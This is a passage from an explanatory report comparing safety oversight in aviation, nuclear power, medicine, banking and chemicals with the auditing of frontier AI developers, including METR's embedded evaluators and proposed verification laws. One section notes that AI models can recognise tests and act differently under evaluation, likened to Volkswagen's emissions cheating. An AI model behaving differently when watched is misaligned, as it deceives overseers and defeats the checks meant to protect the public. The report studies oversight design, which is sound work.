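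A safety case requires the developer to show that its model is safe, which is meant to prevent the kind of drift toward accepting more risk that preceded the Challenger disaster. The company also has to write down its assumptions, for instance that the model can't distinguish a particular test from real use. An outsider can then challenge the weakest assumption without repeating all the company's work.

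A reviewer who finds every claim in a safety case convincing could still reasonably reject the case, because the chances of error can add up. OpenAI's argument for using a model internally, for example, rests on four claims. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is between 5% and 20%, depending on how much the possible errors overlap.

Somebody also has to decide how much proof is enough. Kaur calculates a standard from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, but someone has to make that judgment first. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model seems equally likely at first to be safe or unsafe. The company then needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would take 915 tests without a failure, and distinguishing 0.01%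 from 0.005% would take 92,097.

A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer only if someone outside the company can reject it. A developer that accepts its own safety case is still certifying itself, though with better documentation.

### Could audits create false assurance?

An audit could make the public less safe if people relaxed because of it. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion: after three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A customer could easily remember only that independent experts had approved the system. Companies might also learn to satisfy the auditor's criteria without becoming safer, or look for a lenient auditor. And a report can be out of date within days if the company updates the model.

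Brundage and colleagues acknowledge all these dangers. They also concede that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards, so calling it one could mislead people. They reply that people already rely on companies' unaudited claims, and that auditors can limit the damage by publishing the level of assurance, the assumptions they did not test and the changes that would invalidate the result. They also want an oversight body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

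Kaur suggests a similar discipline for test results. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts, the company should report that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate on such prompts is below about one in 174, rather than just that it observed no harmful answers. Kaur compares this with drug testing. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine kept using trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claims made for them.

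The reply works for process claims and common failures, where an audit can provide evidence and a careful report can state its limits. It is much less convincing for a certificate of alignment, because no auditor could currently support one at any of the four levels, and few customers would read its conditions. An auditor that declined to certify alignment could still report any serious failure it found. That finding would be sound even after a short audit with limited access, as long as others could reproduce the failure without relying on the company's honesty.

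## How do aviation, nuclear power, medicine and banking delegate safety?

Companies in other industries also do much of the safety work on their own products. Aircraft makers test their own aircraft, drug companies run trials of their own drugs, and banks measure their own risks. Governments accept this because the companies have the staff and the data, but governments usually keep the power to set the standard and to stop a company that falls short. Regulators have sometimes used that power too late, and nobody held it in the chemical industry's best-known safety programme.

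### Aviation: employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards for aircraft in the United States and decides whether a new design may carry passengers. Manufacturers do the research and testing. After a serious accident, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and tells the public what went wrong.

The FAA also delegates much of the checking to some of a manufacturer's employees, whom it authorises to approve designs and test results on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to decide as an FAA engineer would. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Flying had become much safer during decades of delegation, so the practice was not obviously reckless.

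The Boeing 737 MAX exposed weaknesses in how aviation delegates safety. Barkett and colleagues trace the problem to competition with Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing could have designed a new aircraft, but modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The new version's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

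The FAA delegated more of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 to Boeing as the project went on. Early in the project, it left 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's authorised employees, and by November 2016 it had left them 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020). An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this authority, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the aircraft.

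The committee also described a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The FAA couldn't rely on its own engineers to catch problems either, because managers had overruled some of them when they raised concerns about certification. Barkett and colleagues conclude that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing when it should have been checking Boeing's work.

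After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA had not grounded the aircraft by then, although it had an estimate of the danger and the legal power to act. No public body has had both for a frontier AI model.

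Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to act on its behalf, and manufacturers can be fined for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also required a panel of experts to review the results. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had made retaliation against employees who act for the FAA harder but still possible.

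An AI company's employees can be in a similar position without any of this protection. Tomek Korbak, whose job included talking to METR, says OpenAI dismissed him over how he did so, while OpenAI says he broke its rules. An aviation regulator could at least have asked whether the employer had punished him for doing what the regulator needed.

### Nuclear power: a regulator and a club

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, sets the legal standard and keeps its own inspectors at every plant. The utilities that run the plants do the daily testing. Since 1979 they have also had a second inspector, which they created themselves.

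They created it after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open in March 1979 and part of a reactor's core melted. The instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. According to Barkett and colleagues, the plant's staff had worked around small faults informally for years, until their practice no longer matched the written procedures. A presidential commission blamed both the industry and the NRC.

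The industry's response was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team compares the plant with the best in the industry, not with the legal minimum, and INPO grades the plant. The grades affect what utilities pay for insurance. INPO does not publish them, but it has announced them at a private annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so executives with badly run plants have had to face peers who knew their grades.

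Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why this worked. After Three Mile Island, every utility knew that another serious accident could turn the public against all reactors. Executives therefore had a selfish reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. There were only a few dozen executives, they met regularly, and INPO gave them a common way to compare their plants. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, since the NRC had also tightened its rules after the accident.

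Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's president and chairman soon left. The letter carried much more weight once the NRC had closed the plant, and Rees thought INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing.

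### Medicines: companies run the trials, but the regulator sees the data

Drug companies do much of the research on new medicines and pay for most of the trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the standard of proof and can stop a trial before it begins. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it.

The FDA did not always have that much power. In 1960, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the FDA objected. That September, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still asking when doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children worldwide but only a small number in the United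 States, most of them children whose mothers had received samples that the company gave to doctors.

One official's persistence had protected American families, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it, and the company had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe.

The FDA also sees much more than the public does. Companies submit detailed records of individual patients, and the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and four colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the FDA, and compared the agency's verdict on each trial with what appeared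 in medical journals.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 positive results out of 51 (94%), while the FDA saw 38 out of 74 (51%). The FDA had approved all of the drugs, so they were not useless, but the journals made them look considerably better than they were.

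With frontier AI, the public is in a position more like the doctor's than the FDA's. A developer decides which of its test results go into a system card, and nobody outside the company has a full list of the tests it ran. The developer may not be leaving out anything important, but readers can't tell from the system card, just as doctors couldn't tell from the drug companies' articles that anything was missing.

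Strict approval makes patients wait for drugs that would help them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that the agencies will delay medicines that AI helps to discover.

### Banking: examiners who work inside

Banks design their own products, build their own risk models and decide which loans to make. Regulators set limits, such as how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses, but they don't approve each decision. Instead, they send examiners to check on the banks. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners work all year with access to confidential records. Examiners can order a bank to fix a problem, and their agencies can fine it or restrict its business. The law requires the examiners' findings to be kept secret.

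The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's customers were mostly technology companies, and it had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, worried customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure seven weeks later. He blamed the bank's managers and directors first. But the supervisors had known about many of the weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Barr concluded that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the problems were, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they had found. In August 2022 they began preparing a formal agreement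 to force it to improve, but they had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

Barr partly blamed a shift in policy after Congress loosened banking rules in 2018. Supervisors told his reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting against a bank. The people who wanted caution had to prove their case, as at NASA before the Challenger launch.

How readily bank examiners should act is still disputed. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, partly because of the risk of AI-enabled attacks, wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, reports that Federal Reserve staff have also been slow to close findings, taking several months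 to update banks' records after the banks had resolved a problem.

### Chemicals: promises without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care, which the Canadian industry had started a few years earlier. Members had to adopt principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the programme's early years, companies assessed their own progress, and the association had no serious penalty for those that made none.

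In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from a public register in which American plants have to report their toxic emissions, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with what would be normal for its size and line of business. They found no evidence that members improved faster than companies that had not joined. If anything, members improved more slowly.

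One explanation is that companies with poor records gain the most from belonging to a respectable programme, and this one didn't force them to change after they joined. But companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies from 2013. They estimated that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by about 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, self-regulation can help companies avoid losses they would bear themselves, but does much less to prevent losses that fall on others.

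AI companies' safety frameworks resemble early Responsible Care in that the companies write them, judge their own compliance and face no penalty under the frameworks for breaking or rewriting them. This evidence suggests that the frameworks would do more for a company's own security, such as against model theft, than for the safety of people outside it. The companies' low scores on protecting model weights don't fit that prediction well, although those scores measured only disclosure.

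### Frontier AI beside the other fields

The table shows who performs the five functions in the United States. For banks, "release" means decisions about what business to do.

| Field | Research | Standard | Testing | Release or pause | Informing the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Manufacturers | FAA | Manufacturers; their own staff do much of the checking for the FAA | FAA | FAA and manufacturers; a separate agency after accidents |
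| Nuclear power | Reactor makers, utilities and government | NRC; INPO sets a higher, voluntary one | Utilities, with inspections by the NRC and INPO | NRC | NRC publishes; INPO keeps its grades private |
| Medicines | Companies and universities | FDA | Companies; the FDA can reanalyse the data | FDA | FDA and companies |
| Banks | Banks | Regulators | Banks, with checks by examiners | Banks; regulators can restrict them | Banks publish accounts; examiners' findings are secret |
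| Chemicals, under early Responsible Care | Companies | Trade association | Companies | Companies | Companies; the government makes them report emissions |
| Frontier AI | Mostly developers | Mostly developers | Developers; outsiders with their consent | Developers, apart from rare government orders | Developers; evaluators within agreed limits |

The companies do most of the research and testing in every row. Frontier AI is unusual in how much say they also have in setting the standard and deciding on release. The chemical row describes only a voluntary programme, but the companies in it were also subject to environmental law. King and Lenox could not have done their study without the government's register of emissions.

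### Failure rates and tests

Under aviation standards, a fault that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate a new aircraft's rate from the known failure rates of its parts, because test-flying it for a billion hours is impractical.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, and that a fleet flies 10 million hours a year. A system that relies on one sensor will receive a bad reading about 100 times a year. Now suppose the system uses two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree. It is dangerous only if both fail in the same hour:

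1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

With the same fleet, that would happen about once in 1,000 years. This assumes the two failures are independent, so it wouldn't hold if a design flaw or a patch of ice affected both sensors. Still, the calculation shows why relying on one sensor for MCAS was a serious mistake, which an engineer could have seen on paper.

Nobody can do this calculation for a frontier model. It has no parts with known rates of misalignment, and if one model monitors another, the two may make the same mistakes. An AI regulator could copy the FAA's powers, but it couldn't expect companies to prove they had met the one-in-a-billion standard.

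Risk estimates in the older fields were less certain when those fields were new. A US government study in 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after American power reactors had run for roughly 400 years combined. If the estimate was right, the chance of such an accident by then was only about 2%. The industry may have been unlucky, but the estimate may also have left out too much, such as operators misreading what the reactor was doing. The NRC was already licensing reactors and could close them before it had reliable failure rates, and an AI regulator wouldn't have to wait for them either.

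Medicine has an accepted test, the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and a drug can't detect that it is in a trial. AI models can recognise tests, a problem regulators have already met in a simpler form. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the behaviour deliberately, while a model may learn it in training without anyone intending it, but the remedy is similar: somebody outside the company has to see how the product behaves in real use.

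### Speed and expertise

Boeing took more than five years to get the 737 MAX from announcement to certification, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a regulator took as long over each model as the FDA does over its reviews, the models would be obsolete by the time they were approved. Bank examination suits a fast-changing industry better, because examiners monitor the company rather than each product. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with a new review after each major release or incident and automatic monitoring of changes in between.

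Regulation also causes part of the difference in speed. Drug companies would release products much faster if the FDA let them. So the pace of AI releases is a good reason to design the checks differently, but a weaker reason to think checks are impossible.

The shortage of experts is a harder problem. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so expertise collects inside the companies, and the gap between them and outsiders widens with each year of progress. Regulators in older industries faced a milder shortage, which is one reason the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers. INPO addressed it by borrowing experts from one utility to inspect another. AI companies could in principle lend staff in the same way, and those staff would understand another company's systems better than most outsiders could.

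Inspections between competing AI companies would be much harder to arrange. In the 1980s, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so they risked little by showing a visitor from another utility how a plant worked. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would learn things that were very valuable to Anthropic. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, looked at American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. It found that sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

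AI companies also have less reason than nuclear operators to fear one another's accidents. In September, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. Rees found that attitude among nuclear executives, but they held it because they expected to suffer for one another's accidents. If OpenAI has a moderate accident, Anthropic may gain its customers. Only an accident bad enough to turn the public or the government against the whole industry would align the companies' interests, and INPO itself began only after an accident of that kind.

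### What carries over

Hatz argues that comparing two very different fields can still be useful, and that it is worthwhile to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. INPO may be such a case, at least as a substitute for a regulator. Its peer pressure depended on two conditions: an accident at one plant would hurt every operator, and the NRC could close a plant. AI has little of either so far.

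Other lessons don't depend on known failure rates or on slow change. The antidepressant study is a reason to give an outside body all of a company's test results, including those it would rather not publish. That would work even though there is no agreed test for alignment, because the body would be checking whether the company's public account matches its private results. The 737 MAX is a reason to protect employees whose job includes reporting problems to outsiders, and to have someone other than the employer choose them.

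Accident investigation would also carry over to AI fairly easily. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. They also want a system for reporting near misses anonymously and without assigning blame, like the one in aviation. An official investigator of the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have needed an invitation from OpenAI or had to worry about being invited again.

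Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the FAA, with compulsory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. He chose aviation because aircraft, like AI, are useful and can kill many people. The FAA is a better model for stopping releases than for checking safety evidence, because Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on its aircraft.

### Are METR's six people like bank examiners?

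Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

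The comparison with bank examiners holds for access, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks it fails on staffing. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important ones unread. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and would treat it as a pilot that should grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, was more enthusiastic and called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

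Krell is probably right that six people are too few to review everything Anthropic does. At Boeing, a few dozen officials could not keep up with 1,500 authorised employees. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had already written up 31 problems, so more people would not have been enough there. The supervisors had the authority to force the bank to act but used it too slowly, and METR has no such authority.

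SE Gyges (2026) makes this the centre of a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. That may be true, but such a strict rule could exclude most of the people able to do the work in such a small field.

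METR's recent work shows Anthropic's control over the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic neither used the veto nor redacted anything. It did redact a lot from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

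The assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also said this work was separate from the embedded team, for which Anthropic has agreed to narrower redactions.

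McCandlish's reasons are sensible, and a bank regulator would also keep such details secret. But a bank regulator can order the bank to change, so its examiners don't need to convince the public. METR can only publish its findings, and when Anthropic removes the evidence, readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. Anthropic is free to disagree and carry on.

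## Who should choose and pay the auditors?

Anthropic chose both Accenture and METR to evaluate its models, and it pays Accenture but not METR. Companies in many other industries also choose and pay their auditors. An auditor in that position can lose a client by reporting bad news, and research outside AI suggests that this risk changes what auditors report.

### An experiment with pollution audits

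In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the state regulator a report. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

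Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants for two years and changed four things for a randomly chosen half:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
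- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Repeat readings at some of these plants showed that 29% of the audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

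Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements.

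They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI differs in that nobody can measure a model's alignment the way a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. But a second evaluator could repeat a test or check that a monitor really processed the sessions in a log. The plants also cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them, so more truthful reports on AI companies would achieve less if nobody had the power to act on them.

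### Enron and the accountants

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work.

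In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew Enron's accounting was aggressive, but they also noted that the fees it paid Andersen could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it as a client. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the Enron work.

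After Andersen staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, so the firm as a whole had good reason to be strict, but the partners who handled Enron owed much of their success to that one client. An AI evaluator's concern for its reputation might likewise fail to protect the public if the staff who assess a developer depend on that developer for their success.

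Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Fees on listed companies pay for most of its work. The law also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit after five years, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

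Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

The new inspections seem to have helped. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and countries that did not. The auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. But many audits are still poor. In 46% of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its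 opinion. The PCAOB deliberately inspects many riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

### The breast implants that passed inspection

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell breast implants needs a certificate from an approved private body, which the company chooses and pays. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

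TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced its visits in advance, PIP hid the industrial silicone, and TÜV did not test the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

TÜV says that PIP deceived it too, and courts have disagreed about whether TÜV was negligent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. So the case doesn't prove that PIP's fees made TÜV lenient, since the rules required little of certifiers. One that volunteered to make surprise visits and run extra tests would have been more expensive and less welcome than its competitors. The EU now requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

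### Licensed private verifiers

Some of the main American proposals for auditing AI companies combine private auditors with a public licence. Gillian Hadfield, who now teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Their system would work in five steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some kind of accident.
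2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing how they would make sure that companies achieve those outcomes.
3. AI companies have to buy oversight from one of the licensed organisations.
4. These organisations choose their own methods and compete for clients.
5. The government checks their results and revokes the licence of any that fail.

American bills now call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). IVOs are attractive because legislators wouldn't have to write technical tests. Legislators would probably write them badly, and the tests would soon be out of date, whereas an IVO could change its tests as soon as a new kind of model appeared.

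Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version called "private governance". Certified companies would gain some protection from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision, and Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, turned his idea into a model law for states.

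The legal protection gives companies a reason to join voluntarily, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient verifier, because a company that failed its assessment would lose a defence in court as well as some good publicity.

The fifth step is the hardest for frontier AI. A government could judge verifiers of self-driving cars by comparing crash counts, because there would be enough crashes. But it can't wait for several AI catastrophes to learn which verifiers were too lenient.

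### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make this kind of verification compulsory for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Developers would have to retain an IVO if, over three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. All developers above a much lower threshold, including the largest, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough.

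The IVO would have the right to see unredacted records and talk to staff. At least every six months, it would send its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't tone it down first. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

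This would solve two problems that METR has faced. An IVO wouldn't need a company's goodwill to get access, and its findings would go to someone with the power to act. The public would see a redacted report, but the Commerce official could review redactions that seemed too broad.

The standard is loose. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expects the model to cure diseases might accept a risk that another would reject. Both could defend their conclusions, and a developer could hire the more optimistic verifier.

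The FRONTIER Act is also stricter about pay for the yearly compliance audits than for the IVOs. A compliance auditor's fee may not depend on its findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no such rule about fees, but it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations, which could add one. Even with such a rule, a developer that dislikes the findings can hire a different auditor next time.

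An IVO would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. A victim would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, a single catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, and few would take the job. But a merely careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence.

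### What the states have passed

AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in spring 2026 under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislative record reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but AI Frontiers says the bill failed. The confusion may have arisen because legislators removed the provision that made the bill famous. Under that provision, which appeared in an early version, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed body had certified its model, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

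The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no company has to hire one. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that met a recognised standard would count as relevant evidence but would not settle the case.

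A June version of the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis. Legislators dropped the commission too. The analysis lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor, AI safety groups among its supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents.

A companion law, AB 1405, passed the same day and regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who carries out certain AI audits in California must register with the state, which can investigate misconduct and remove auditors from the register. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit. Losing that waiting period is important, because an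 auditor who hopes to join Anthropic soon after auditing it has a reason to please it during the audit. State officials estimated that running the 2025 version of the register would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) analysis.

California has decided who may call themselves an AI auditor but has not yet required frontier developers to have one. Illinois has enacted audit duties. The FRONTIER Act would block new state requirements on auditing and verification for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

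### Would developers hire lenient verifiers?

AI Frontiers objects that under all these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Fathom replies that the federal bill requires competing verifiers to meet the same public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work is inadequate. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to become a trusted sign of quality, as a financial audit is.

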